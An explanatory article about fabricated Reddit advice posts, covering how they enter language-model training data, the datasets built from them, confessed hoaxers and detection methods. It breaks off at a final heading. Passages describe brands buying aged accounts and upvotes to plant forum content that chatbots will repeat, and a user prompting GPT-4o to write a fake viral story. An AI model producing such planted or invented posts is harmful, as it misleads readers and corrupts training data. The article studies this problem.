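# Fabricated advice-seeking posts in training data and the norms language models learn from them

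## How do posts from advice forums end up in language models?

An advice forum is an online message board where people publish *advice posts*, which describe a personal situation and ask strangers for advice or for a judgment, such as who was in the wrong. The best-known advice forums are on Reddit, an American site made up of user-run boards called subreddits, whose names all begin with "r/". Most writers there use pseudonyms, and readers usually have only the post itself to go on. Some people invent dilemmas as jokes, hoaxes or bids for attention, and language models now write some of the invented posts. A *fabricated post* is an advice post whose central events did not happen, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

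Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text that include posts from advice forums. If many of those posts are fabricated, a model might get a skewed picture of how often certain conflicts happen, such as a bride disinviting her sister from the wedding, and of how a sensible person responds. How serious that risk is depends partly on which posts are included, at which stage of training, and whether anyone checks them first.

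### The forums and their verdicts

Reddit began letting users create their own boards in January 2008, and r/relationships appeared that July. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) traces r/relationship_advice to 2009, when Ryan Lester, a high school student, created it. He wanted to draw questions about love lives away from r/AskReddit, a general question board whose regulars had tired of them. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started r/AmItheAsshole in 2013 because he wanted a ruling on an argument over the office thermostat and r/AskReddit kept rejecting his question.

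By late 2024, r/AmItheAsshole had 15.5 million members, r/relationship_advice had between 12 and 14 million (Reagle gives both figures), r/relationships had 3.5 million, and r/legaladvice had 2.6 million. Most of r/AmItheAsshole's growth came in its later years. It received 234 posts in 2014 and 134,915 in 2020, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), and the average thread grew from about 11 comments to about 80 over the same period.

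Its verdict system sets r/AmItheAsshole apart. The poster describes a conflict, and commenters answer with an abbreviation: YTA ("you're the asshole", meaning the poster is at fault), NTA (the poster is not), ESH (everyone is), NAH (no one is) or INFO (the story leaves out something that matters). After 18 hours, a bot tallies the comments and labels the post. The commenter with the most upvoted reply in a thread earns a point towards a joke rank such as "Craptain". According to its rules, the forum does not give advice, but Reagle includes it in the advice genre because someone who asks for a ruling is asking how to understand their situation.

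*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) includes a typical small case. When an insurance salesperson knocked, the poster said "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor could speak, and shut the door. A friend thought this was rude. All seven commenters who gave a verdict put the salesperson in the wrong, which makes the post an NTA ("not the asshole"). The record consists of three short paragraphs and seven votes, and it would look the same if the poster had invented the visit.

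### Where the posts enter training

Developers train a modern assistant in stages, and advice posts can come in at each of them.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point in the text, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The procedure rewards accurate prediction of a post's text whether the post is true or fabricated. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar criticism of the next stage of training, where this kind of objective does not distinguish a serious error, such as making up facts, from a trivial choice between synonyms.

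One group of OpenAI models, for example, was pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens from Common Crawl (a public crawl of the web), WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to), books and Wikipedia. Advice posts can enter a mix like this in several ways. Nearly all of Reddit is publicly viewable, and podcasts, blogs and video channels retell its most popular threads, so the same story may appear at several web addresses. This doesn't show what share of the mix is advice posts.

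The next step is *finetuning*, in which the developer trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often examples of a task done well. Forum posts suit this because they already include the answer. Many Reddit posters end a long story with a one-line summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and Stiennon and colleagues finetuned models to write that line from the story. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *TuringAdvice*, finetuned models to write the replies. Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict how commenters would divide over who was at fault. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, asked the simpler question of whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way, as part of a benchmark called ETHICS. They meant the benchmark to measure a model's ethical knowledge and thought it too small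 to teach any.

*Preference training* uses comparisons instead of model answers. The summarisation work at OpenAI was an early demonstration, and it ran in three steps. Paid labelers saw a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. The team then trained a second model, the reward model, to give each summary a score $r$ that agreed with the labelers' choices. For a post $x$, the quantity to minimise was

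$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen summary scores well above the rejected one. In the last step, reinforcement learning pushed the summarising model towards high-scoring outputs, less a penalty for drifting too far from its finetuned starting point.

In this formula, $x$ is the post, which is taken as given. The labelers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post, and they counted a summary as accurate if everything it stated was in the post. A perfect summary of a fabricated post would therefore get the top score. Human feedback of this kind doesn't train a model to doubt the story, though that isn't a flaw in a summarisation experiment.

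Reddit votes can also take the place of paid labelers. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues used them this way in 2022 for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Stanford describes as 385,000 preferences between pairs of top-level comments. The dataset treats a comment as the preferred answer if it was posted later than the other but ended with a higher score, since earlier comments have more time to collect votes. Forum users' preferences among answers thus become the training signal, which should affect a model's advice more than summaries do. Personal dilemmas have only a modest place in the dataset, though, because its builders favoured boards where answers need some grounding in fact over boards that run on personal experience. The closest board to the forums described above is r/legaladvice. Later users may narrow the selection further, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference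 Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) draws only on the boards for academia, baking, engineering and philosophy.

### What the dataset builders kept and threw away

| Dataset | Size | Forums | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, as filtered by Stiennon and colleagues | 123,169 posts with summaries, from about 3 million | r/relationships 54.25%, r/AskReddit 13.23%, r/relationship_advice 7.45%, r/tifu (stories of personal blunders) 6.58%, 25 others | Approved forums only; no duplicates, updates, graphic sex or suicide; body up to 512 tokens, summary 24 to 48 |
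| Scruples, by Lourie and colleagues | 32,766 anecdotes, 626,714 judgments | r/AmItheAsshole, November 2018 to April 2019 | No deleted, very short or moderators' posts |
| ETHICS, long scenarios, by Hendrycks and colleagues | About 11,000 | r/AmItheAsshole | At least 100 votes and 95% agreement; nothing highly sexual or political |
| TuringAdvice training set, by Zellers and colleagues | 188,000 situations, 616,000 replies | Ten, among them r/relationships, r/Advice, r/Marriage and r/legaladvice | Post and reply each score 10 or more; reply has at least a tenth of the top reply's score |
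| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 comparisons | 18, from cooking to legal advice | The later comment must outscore the earlier one |

In the TL;DR dataset, 64% of the training posts are about relationships or family, counting those from the two relationship boards and r/dating_advice (2.44%). Stiennon and colleagues noted that this skew might make their models less general. Their list of forums does not include r/AmItheAsshole. The experiments in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still used 93,000 preference pairs built on the dataset.

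The filters in the table screen for length, topic, popularity, agreement and format, but none tests whether the events in a post took place. *Scruples* is the most instructive case because it did consider realism. It sought to avoid reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It argued that fiction and non-fiction both probably misrepresent the situations people meet, and used r/AmItheAsshole as a source of "real-life anecdotes" instead. Each anecdote has a label for whether the event occurred, but the label comes from the tag that the forum requires at the start of a title. "AITA" (am I the asshole) becomes HISTORICAL, and "WIBTA" (would I be) becomes HYPOTHETICAL. An invented story is therefore labeled HISTORICAL if its poster tags it "AITA".

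Lourie and colleagues also checked their filters by hand on 625 posts and 625 comments. The post filter scored 99% on F1, a measure that combines missed items with false alarms. It separated usable posts from unusable ones much as a human annotator would, and more than half of the raw posts were unusable. The score doesn't measure whether the stories in the posts were true, because the annotators had no way to check.

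Zellers and colleagues assumed the posts were genuine. They preferred Reddit to paid crowd workers because its users bring real problems, which earlier research suggested differ from the hypothetical ones that workers make up. They also chose not to test their models by posting machine-written replies on the forum, since someone with a real problem might act on bad advice. That caution was clearly right, because one cannot tell in advance which posters are sincere, but they did not test whether the 188,000 posts were genuine.

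Whether the stories are true matters less for ETHICS, because about half of its commonsense-morality scenarios are short ones that Hendrycks and colleagues paid crowd workers to invent. The 95% rule selects for one-sided cases. The benchmark's builders added up the upvotes behind each judgment and kept a post only if nearly all of them supported the same one. A story about a blameless narrator and a cruel mother-in-law passes that test more easily than one in which both are partly at fault, whether or not the story is true.

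Score thresholds might remove some fabricated posts, if readers vote down stories they suspect are invented. They might equally favour fabrication, because a writer who invents a story can include whatever attracts votes. None of the dataset builders measured which effect is larger. One TL;DR filter drops any post whose title begins with "Update" or "Edit". This probably discards evidence of fabrication, because a follow-up is one of the few places where readers can check a story for inconsistencies. The TuringAdvice training set keeps its updates.

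### Deleted posts and surviving copies

A post that its author deletes, or that moderators take down as fake, may remain in the datasets. For years most researchers got their Reddit data from Pushshift, an outside service that often copied posts within a day of their appearing. *Scruples* and the TuringAdvice training set come from it. A filter for deleted posts can only remove those the archive has recorded as deleted.

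Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, sampled submissions to three advice forums from March onwards in each of three years and checked whether they had since been deleted or removed. Authors had deleted roughly half of them. In the table, the first figure is the share that authors deleted and the second is the share that moderators removed; one post can count in both.

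| Forum | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Advice | 51.6% / 9.7% | 53.0% / 12.3% | 47.4% / 42.8% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 45.8% / 13.9% | 48.9% / 47.1% | 43.1% / 78.4% |
| r/relationship_advice | 55.9% / 9.5% | 58.9% / 9.8% | 53.7% / 48.0% |

On a group of technology boards in 2022, authors deleted only 20% of their posts. Most deletions came within the first day or week, so an archive that copies posts soon after they appear holds many that their authors then deleted.

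These figures include many sincere posts, so they are not a count of fakes. Reagle interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts, usually because they feared being recognised or because they had their answer and wanted no more replies. Only one described inventing stories and deleting them to hide contradictions in the account's history. Moderators also remove posts for many reasons, and on r/relationship_advice a bot removes the text of any post that becomes too popular. A dataset builder who excluded every deleted post would therefore lose mostly sincere ones, and would still keep any hoax that its author left up.

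On r/AmItheAsshole, a bot reposts each story as a comment as soon as it appears, so that the discussion still makes sense if the poster deletes the original. Lourie and colleagues took their text from that comment because posters often edit a story in response to the verdicts, and an edited version could reveal the answer to a model being tested. As a result, their dataset would miss any confession or correction later added to the original post. Other copies are on "undelete" websites and in research collections built from Pushshift, which at one point had a backlog of more than a year in handling users' removal requests.

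Free access narrowed in 2023, when Reddit restricted its data interface. Pushshift shut down and later reopened for moderators only. Older bulk copies of its data still circulate, and Reagle used them for the 2025 history. AI companies can now pay for access. Reddit announced an agreement with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI that May, both of which provide direct access to Reddit posts. Neither company has made public how many advice posts it has trained on, at which stage, or whether it drops posts that authors delete or moderators remove as fake.

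## Who invents dilemmas, and why?

A dataset builder who wanted to leave out fabricated posts would first have to define them. Whether the events happened is easily confused with who wrote the text, but these are separate questions, because a language model can write up a real quarrel between sisters and a person can invent one without a model's help.

| | A person wrote the text | A language model wrote the text |
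|---|---|---|
| **The central events happened** | Sincere post, perhaps with some exaggeration | True story that AI polished, translated or drafted |
| **The central events did not happen** | Hoax, satirical post, or real incident altered until the conflict itself is invented | Invention that someone prompted a model to write |

Every post in the bottom row is fabricated, and every post in the right-hand column is AI-written. If the concern is that a model will misjudge how often brides disinvite their sisters, whether a post is fabricated matters much more than whether an AI wrote it.

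True stories polished by AI are the easiest to mistake for fabricated ones. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit boards that restrict AI-generated content. The moderators generally opposed such content but saw honest uses for it. One from r/changemyview, where people invite others to change their opinions, would accept a post that was mostly the poster's own words with some help from ChatGPT. Three mentioned non-native English speakers. A dataset builder who removed all AI-written posts would lose these people's true stories and still keep every hoax written without AI.

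Embellished stories are harder to classify. Chelsey, a 21-year-old student, wrote an essay about inventing posts for r/relationship_advice. She based one of them on a real date, when she quietly broke wind beside her new boyfriend, who said it was okay and went on talking. In her post, a man describes a girlfriend who did the same thing loudly in bed, left upset and ignored his texts for four days. The post is fabricated because the rift he wants advice about never happened. Changing only the names and the city would not have made it fabricated.

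A satirical post is also fabricated, but its writer wants some readers to see through it. On r/AmITheAngel, users parody the stories on r/AmItheAsshole and pick apart the ones they don't believe. A moderator of both r/AmITheAngel and the similar r/AmITheDevil told Reagle that r/AmITheAngel's users are more likely than r/AmITheDevil's to call out fakes. People who read a parody on r/AmITheAngel know what kind of board it is, but if a scraper keeps the text and drops the board's name, the parody appears in the training data as an ordinary account of a family feud.

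### Hoax letters before Reddit

Advice columns have received hoax letters almost from the start. The first column ran in the *Athenian Mercury*, a London magazine whose publisher, John Dunton, made up its expertise, according to Review of Journalism's *Old Questions, New World*. In 1693 Elkanah Settle wrote in under a pseudonym to support the editors, with authoritative quotations, and they printed the letter with thanks. Two months later Settle revealed the trick in a play manuscript, *The New Athenian Comedy*. Reagle (2025) recounts this hoax in the talk *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, along with a 1978 hoax about houseplants that fooled Ann Landers, one of the most widely read columnists in America. Landers told readers that "the face with the egg on it is mine". In a 1991 survey, most newspaper editors believed they often received bogus submissions.

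In 2004 a fake letter also reached "Dear Abby", the rival column that Landers's twin sister had founded. Its plot came from a 1990 episode of *The Simpsons*. The writer, supposedly a mother of three, said her selfish husband had given her a bowling ball for her birthday, drilled to fit his own fingers. She had taken up bowling to spite him and fallen in love with a man at the lanes, and she wanted to know what to do. Abby advised her to tell her husband. A newspaper editor recognised the plot a day after the syndicate sent the column out, CBS News reported, and the syndicate withdrew the column. A few papers printed it anyway, according to Snopes' *Dear Abby Simpsons Column* (2004), whose author, David Mikkelson, admits to having fooled Landers in 1994 with a letter based on an urban legend.

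Mikkelson was testing a columnist, but other people send in legends as their own experience. *Writing Fake Letters to Dear Abby* (Museum of Hoaxes, 2014) describes these as by far the largest group of fake letters, ahead of pranks on the columnist and pranks on a third person. In 1991, for example, a man who said he was a photographer told Abby that his video of a wedding showed the groom stealing cash from the bride's father. Abby told him to show the father the tape. The story had been going around throughout the 1980s. The Museum guesses that such writers want the status that comes from having an interesting experience. Legends are a problem for a language model because many people may claim the same one, leaving multiple records of an event that may never have happened.

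More recently Bennett Madison, an author of children's books, confessed to writing at least 12 fake letters that Slate's "Dear Prudence" had answered. One, about a husband who wouldn't take off his mask even for sex, inspired a segment on *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, according to Mediaite's *Writer Confesses to Sending Fake Letters to Slate Advice Column*. All these letters got past a columnist, and usually editors too, before publication, whereas on Reddit moderators deal with a post after it appears.

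### The fabricators of Reddit

In 2020 a cartoonist who goes by CartoonsHateHer published *The Troll Handbook*, which recounts 77 hoaxes in 16 subreddits. In one, a bride sorts her wedding guests into the school houses from *Harry Potter* and is shocked when they complain. The bride also mentions, as if everyone knew it, that Lenin belonged to Slytherin. CartoonsHateHer told MEL Magazine that she put an odd detail like this into most of her posts as a signature. She chose weddings because drama about them is "always slightly believable". For years she was content to amuse herself and her family, but she began to claim her work in public after a sports podcast read out one of her posts without knowing who wrote it. Reddit banned a few of her accounts in 2019 and blocked her more thoroughly in 2020.

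In *AITA for making over 40+ fake posts on reddit?*, Valentine, a 24-year-old from Venezuela, confesses to almost a year of fake posts and lists 43 titles. Valentine had sometimes asked Reddit for advice about real problems and received one or two comments. An invented story from a new account drew an immediate response, and most readers believed it until moderators deleted it. Valentine then made a routine of opening another account, researching a topic, drafting a story, correcting the grammar with LanguageTool and DeepL Write, and answering commenters in character. Thirteen of the titles mention a daughter, and the narrators include husbands, parents of grown children and someone with a bakery. A model trained on these posts would learn a 24-year-old's invented version of middle-aged family life.

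Other people have also admitted to inventing posts, including some whom Vice interviewed for its coverage of *r/relationships*. Most suspected cases never end in a confession, though. In 2022 a user posted about her marriage on r/relationships, then wrote on r/legaladvice two weeks later that her five-year-old was neither her child nor her husband's, because the hospital had switched two babies. By her account, over 51 days the family repeated the genetic tests, found a lawyer, hired a private investigator, traced their biological child, reached a settlement with the hospital and started adoption proceedings. One commenter compared it to a television series that has to cram everything into its last episode. Moderators removed her posts from three subreddits and tagged one "Suspected fake". She had also written that her husband recognised their story on the YouTube channel Mark Narrations,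 but Reagle says no such story exists there. This is good circumstantial evidence that she made the story up, but it doesn't prove it.

*Can LLMs Shape Online Discourse?* describes the clearest example of an AI-written invention, an experiment from August 2024. The experimenter asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for an r/AmItheAsshole story that would attract engagement and NTA verdicts, generated a few, picked one on instinct and posted it from a fresh account. Moderators removed it eleven hours later, citing their rule against parody or satire. By then it had 1.3 million views, 10,522 upvotes and 1,184 comments, and 96.16% of the verdicts were NTA. One person suggested that AI had written it, and other users downvoted that comment. The experiment shows how little work a successful fabrication now takes. It covers a single post and has no human-written story for comparison, so it cannot show that GPT-4o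 is especially good at this.

People who confess to fabricating posts are an unrepresentative sample of those who do it. CartoonsHateHer wanted credit, Valentine felt guilty, and Chelsey and Madison got material for an essay. Someone who builds up accounts to sell or writes for a political campaign has good reason to keep quiet. Reagle (2026), in *Carefully Using 'Big-but-Intimate Data'*, lists one "probable hoaxer" among the Redditors whose stories a forthcoming book quotes at length, and that person never responded.

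Confessions are also hard to check, because they come from people who admit to lying and because deletions have removed much of the evidence. Valentine says there were many more than 43 but could find only those. Confessions are close to useless for estimating how much is fabricated. Even if all 43 had gone to r/AmItheAsshole in 2020, they would have been about one in 3,100 of that year's posts, and nobody knows how many other people did the same thing. Confessions are much better evidence of how people fabricate and what they hope to get from it.

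### What the motives do to the stories

Most of the people who confess wanted attention, and Chelsey's essay describes which of her posts got it. She set out to write wholesome stories with happy endings to offset the forum's gloomy view of relationships. Her first post, about a boyfriend who avoided meeting her dog, went almost unread. Her second, in which a man finds his ex-wife on a dating app, took more than an hour to write and got four comments. The one about the girlfriend who fled took 20 minutes and passed 2,500 upvotes overnight. When she later used her real account to ask a sincere question about cheering up her boyfriend from a distance, two people replied publicly. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and one hit may be luck. But Valentine also found that real problems got little attention and invented ones got a lot, which gives anyone with that experience a reason to make the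 next story stronger.

Votes would push extreme posts to the top even if nobody lied. Chelsey read the 50 most upvoted posts of all time on r/relationship_advice and found repeated accounts of men with frighteningly unstable wives and girlfriends, and of women whose partners drugged, choked or hit them. Few of the relationships ended happily. She could not tell which posts were fabricated, and some of the worst may well be true. Fabrication adds to the number of extreme posts because people can invent terrible events they haven't experienced.

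A writer who wants a particular verdict also needs someone to blame. Michet, in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit*, describes enemies who persecute the narrator preposterously and later beg for forgiveness, and courts that grant a divorce within weeks or days. Madison's rule was that a good letter must be plausible but also ridiculous, and Going To Maine (2021) used that rule as the title of a post about the confession. The GPT-4o story was similarly written to fit a verdict chosen in advance. Its 96% agreement would probably have met the 95% rule that Hendrycks and colleagues set for ETHICS.

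Some fabricated posts have no villain, however. Valentine's titles include disputes over refusing to eat meat, selling a games console and failing to compliment a niece at her quinceañera (a fifteenth-birthday party). Valentine wrote partly to practise English and storytelling, and researched topics to make the stories believable. Posts like these might barely distort a model's estimate of how often such quarrels happen, as long as the writer's guess about ordinary life is reasonably accurate. Satire is more likely to distort it, because the joke usually depends on somebody behaving absurdly.

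Plots also go in and out of fashion. CartoonsHateHer lists husbands obsessed with a niche hobby, infertile couples who make insane requests of a surrogate, and wildly religious mothers. Michet adds brides, bad mothers and whichever group popular culture has lately been demonising. A story about a demonised group could be propaganda or just a bid for votes, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text alone. In a few cases, the evidence that the poster had a cause is firmer. Reagle's talk includes a pro-anorexia activist who trolled r/legaladvice in 2016, and a moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues about an operation that tried to sway a narrative using accounts whose karma (reputation score) had been inflated by automated comments.

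Karma can also be worth money, because some boards only let accounts post if they have enough of it. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), from a small news site, describes how a brand can buy an old account, plus upvotes at two cents each, to plant a recommendation that chatbots will repeat. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports a similar practice on r/biohackers, a board about supplements and longevity. Its moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormones because, they said, companies selling them were spamming the board in the hope that chatbots would scrape it. Neither report concerns advice posts. A popular dilemma would be a quick way to build up an account's karma, but the confessed fabricators did not work like that. Valentine, for example, opened a new account for story after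 story, so there was little karma to sell on any one account.

The pull of narration channels is better documented. One TikTok channel that reads out Reddit stories in a machine voice had 3.5 million followers by late 2024, and Mark Narrations had 180 million views, according to Reagle. Valentine's "ultimate goal" was to hear a story read on a favourite podcast, which happened a few times. Many in these audiences may not care whether a story is true. Michet suspects that they often know it isn't and play along, as wrestling fans do, because invented cases let them debate stranger moral questions than real life provides. Gawker's *Enjoy Obviously Fake Advice-Column Letters for What They Are* similarly defends fake advice letters as a shared chance to yell about something. If that is right, some of the people replying to a fabricated post are playing along, and a dataset records their replies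 as advice.

These audiences also want to know what happened next. Genuine updates are rare because most posters abandon or delete their accounts, yet r/BestofRedditorUpdates compiles about ten updated stories a day. Of the 50 top posts that Chelsey examined, 32 were updates or contained detailed ones. A fabricator can always supply a sequel, and at least six of Valentine's 43 titles are follow-ups. Chelsey's update to her own most popular story, in which the man followed the best suggestions from the comments and won his girlfriend back, got 2,578 upvotes. The commenters' advice may have been sound, but Chelsey invented the evidence that it worked.

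## Can an invented post be told from a true one?

To test a method for detecting fabricated posts, researchers need posts they already know to be true or invented, and such posts are almost impossible to get from advice forums. Confessions identify a few dozen invented posts, but the people who wrote them are unusual. True posts are harder to confirm because the poster uses a pseudonym, nobody else in the story is named, and the quarrel left no record. Even the post about a hospital baby swap, which should have left plenty of records, was only tagged "Suspected fake".

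Moderators' removals are unreliable labels for invented posts. A classifier trained on them would learn to predict which stories moderators suspect, and its examples of true posts would include the most convincing hoaxes, which moderators had left up.

Researchers have mostly studied substitutes for anonymous posts. Some pay people to write true and invented stories. Others test whether a text was written by a language model, which is easier to study because they can generate the machine-written examples themselves. How well either kind of result applies to an anonymous post depends on the details of the experiment.

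### Remembered and imagined stories

The nearest thing to a labelled set of advice posts is probably Hippocorpus, a collection of 6,854 short, diary-like stories that Sap, Horvitz and colleagues built for *Recollection versus Imagination*. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. One group wrote 15 to 25 sentences about a memorable event from the past six months, plus a summary of two or three sentences. Workers in a second group each made up a story to fit one of these summaries. Some months later, members of the first group retold their own stories, with the summary as a reminder. This gave 2,779 recalled stories, 2,756 imagined ones and 1,319 retold ones. The team had to rely on the workers' own claims that the recalled events had happened.

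The main measure is called sequentiality. Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, computed it with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. For a sentence $s_i$ in a story about topic $T$, it is

$$c(s_i) = -\frac{1}{|s_i|}\Big[\log p(s_i \mid T) - \log p(s_i \mid T, s_{0:i-1})\Big]$$

where $|s_i|$ is the length of the sentence. The language model first gives the probability of the sentence when it has only the topic to go on, meaning the worker's summary. It then gives the probability again with all the preceding sentences included. The score is the improvement, adjusted for length, and a story's score is the average over its sentences. A high score means that each sentence follows predictably from the ones before it.

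The reasoning is that someone who invents a wedding relies on common knowledge of how weddings go, while someone who remembers one also has details the plot doesn't need. In one recalled story, about spraying a hummingbird with a garden hose, the narrator mentions feeling low because friends were busy and work was slow. Imagined stories did score 0.52 standard deviations higher in the first paper. Recalled stories contained more concrete events ("I visited my mom" counts, but "I should visit my mom" doesn't), though that difference was only 0.10. Neither paper reports how often these measures would classify a single story correctly.

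The result on sequentiality has not held up well. Sunny, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *From Stories to Statistics*, repeated the analysis on 2,395 matched pairs with newer models and at first got the same result. Then they changed where the topic came from. The table gives the average difference within a pair, divided by the spread of those differences. A positive number means the imagined story scored higher.

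| Source of the topic | Difference |
|---|---|
| Summary by the person who remembered the event | +0.57 |
| A language model's summary of the recalled story | +0.37 |
| A language model's summary of the imagined story | −0.10 |
| A language model's summary of either story, chosen at random | +0.13 |

The original topics gave recalled stories an advantage because the same person had written both the story and the summary used as its topic. With these summaries and Meta's Llama 3.1 model, the average log-probability given the topic alone was −3.39 for imagined stories and −3.12 for recalled ones. When the model also had the preceding sentences, the figures were nearly equal, at −2.48 and −2.46. Nearly all of the gap in sequentiality therefore came from how well the summary matched the story rather than how the story flowed.

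If the differences follow a bell curve, a person who always picked the higher-scoring story in a pair as the invented one would be right about 72% of the time in the first row and 55% in the last. A forum reader would probably do worse, because they have no true version of the same story for comparison.

Sunny and colleagues also found no difference between 4,175 pairs of matched paragraphs from autobiographies and biographies. This is weaker evidence against the measure, because biographies also describe real events and editors may have smoothed the autobiographies. In a larger replication, *Fiction Flows* (2026), Piper, Hamilton and colleagues again saw the contrast in Hippocorpus shrink substantially when they varied the method. But they found that published fiction flows more predictably than narrative non-fiction when the measure uses only the part that includes the preceding sentences.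 *Context is Enough* (2025) supports this simpler version, having found that it tracked the marks people had given essays for features such as organisation and cohesion. There may be a real difference between novels and memoirs, but it is unclear whether it extends to a hoax typed in 20 minutes, and a sincere poster who organises a story well would also score high.

Repetition also makes true stories harder to tell from invented ones. In the first Hippocorpus paper, Sap and colleagues found that retold stories flowed more predictably than the originals and contained fewer concrete events. Stories about events that people often thought or talked about showed the same pattern. The choice of topic may explain some of the change in flow, but not the loss of concrete events. People who ask strangers to judge a family feud have probably thought or talked about it many times already, which would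 make their true stories look more like invented ones.

Hippocorpus also can't be used to test what might be the best clue, an implausible plot. The people who imagined stories worked from summaries of events that had supposedly happened, so their plots were as plausible as the true ones. Someone who fabricates a post chooses the plot and may get the facts wrong. A divorce that a court grants within days, for example, is suspicious however the sentences flow.

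### Lies told for researchers

Writers in studies of lying have a motive closer to a hoaxer's, because they are at least trying to pass off something false. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, start from the finding that people who judge lies by intuition do no better than chance. They finetuned FLAN-T5, a fairly small Google language model, on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans, and it reached 79.31% accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower on an advice forum, for several reasons.

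One reason invented posts are hard to detect is that lies often contain mostly truth. *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) found that a typical deceptive statement was about two-thirds truthful. The false third came largely from the writer's own past experiences, and its language differed little from that of the truthful parts. Chelsey mixed truth and invention in this way in the post about the girlfriend who fled. A classifier that relies on wording has little evidence of deception when most of the post describes real events.

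A forum hoaxer has time to research and redraft, and a popular hoax has already fooled many readers. If a classifier was trained on statements that people wrote for an experiment, its training data probably included little that resembles such a post.

Chatbots may be unreliable judges of whether a post is true. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports on 12 experiments in which more than 19,000 simulated AI judges assessed human statements. The AI judges were much less accurate than people and leaned towards answering "lie". Newer models may well do better, but if most posts in a dataset are true, a filter that leans towards "lie" risks discarding many of them.

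Satire should be easier to detect, and the board's name can serve as a label for parodies on r/AmITheAngel. A classifier trained to separate them from posts on r/AmItheAsshole might do well, but it could do so by learning one board's in-jokes and habits. Its supposedly sincere examples would also include every hoax on r/AmItheAsshole. A deadpan parody like the *Harry Potter* wedding, posted where readers expect real problems, would be the hardest to detect, because a classifier would have to recognize the humor.

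### Detectors of AI writing

The most developed tools detect whether a language model wrote a text, not whether its story is invented. Many of them rely on the fact that language models tend to choose probable words more consistently than people do.

Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues published in 2024, turns this into a score. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give it as

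$$d(x) = \frac{\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) - \sum_t \mathbb{E}_v\big[\log p(v \mid x_{\le t})\big]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_v\big[\log p(v \mid x_{\le t})\big]}}$$

where $x$ is the text, $x_{\le t}$ is everything up to position $t$, and $v$ stands for any token that could come next. The calculation goes as follows.

1. At each position, a scoring model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It need not be the model suspected of writing the text.
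2. The first sum adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.
3. The second sum adds up the average log-probability that the scoring model would get if it picked each token at random according to its own probabilities.
4. The difference shows whether the text is more or less predictable than the scoring model's own random choices. Dividing by the typical size of random variation puts different texts on a common scale.

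Suppose a sentence begins "My sister ruined my", and the scoring model gives "wedding" a probability of 0.7, "party" 0.2 and "funeral" 0.1. The natural logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Their average, weighted by the probabilities, is −0.80, and their standard deviation is 0.70. "Wedding" therefore scores (−0.36 + 0.80) / 0.70, or about +0.6, and "funeral" scores about −2.1. One word's score proves nothing, but the scores add up to a high total when likely words appear repeatedly in a text.

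Ibrahim and Zaki measured how well this works on Reddit because they were studying whether ChatGPT had reduced the number of people asking for help there. They took 300 real posts written before ChatGPT on boards such as r/legaladvice and r/relationship_advice. Four language models then wrote a new post for each title, in "plain casual prose as a real redditor would write it", and a reply to each original post. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random machine-written text scores above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Binoculars is a second detector that uses a pair of language models.

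| Model that wrote the text | Posts, Fast-DetectGPT | Posts, Binoculars | Comments, Fast-DetectGPT | Comments, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.794 | 0.939 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.916 | 0.963 | 0.664 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.889 | 0.935 | 0.585 | 0.768 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.552 | 0.698 |

Generated comments are harder to detect than generated posts, which are fairly easy to tell from human ones. Fast-DetectGPT can barely distinguish replies by DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 from human replies. This matters because the replies contain the advice. GLM-5.2, the only one of the four models released in 2026, was the hardest to detect in every column. One model is not enough to establish a trend, but it would be optimistic to expect the scores to hold for its successors.

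These conditions also favour the detector, because each post came straight from a model after a single simple prompt, whereas real posters edit the result, mix it with their own sentences or ask for a style that detectors miss. Ibrahim and Zaki compared average scores across groups of boards, so that any constant bias in the detector would cancel out. They never used the score to label an individual post.

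More importantly, the score does not measure whether the events happened. A true account of a divorce will tend to score high if GPT-4o rewrites it. Valentine's stories about a nonexistent daughter would probably score much like any other human writing, apart from whatever the grammar tools changed.

### Who is wrongly flagged

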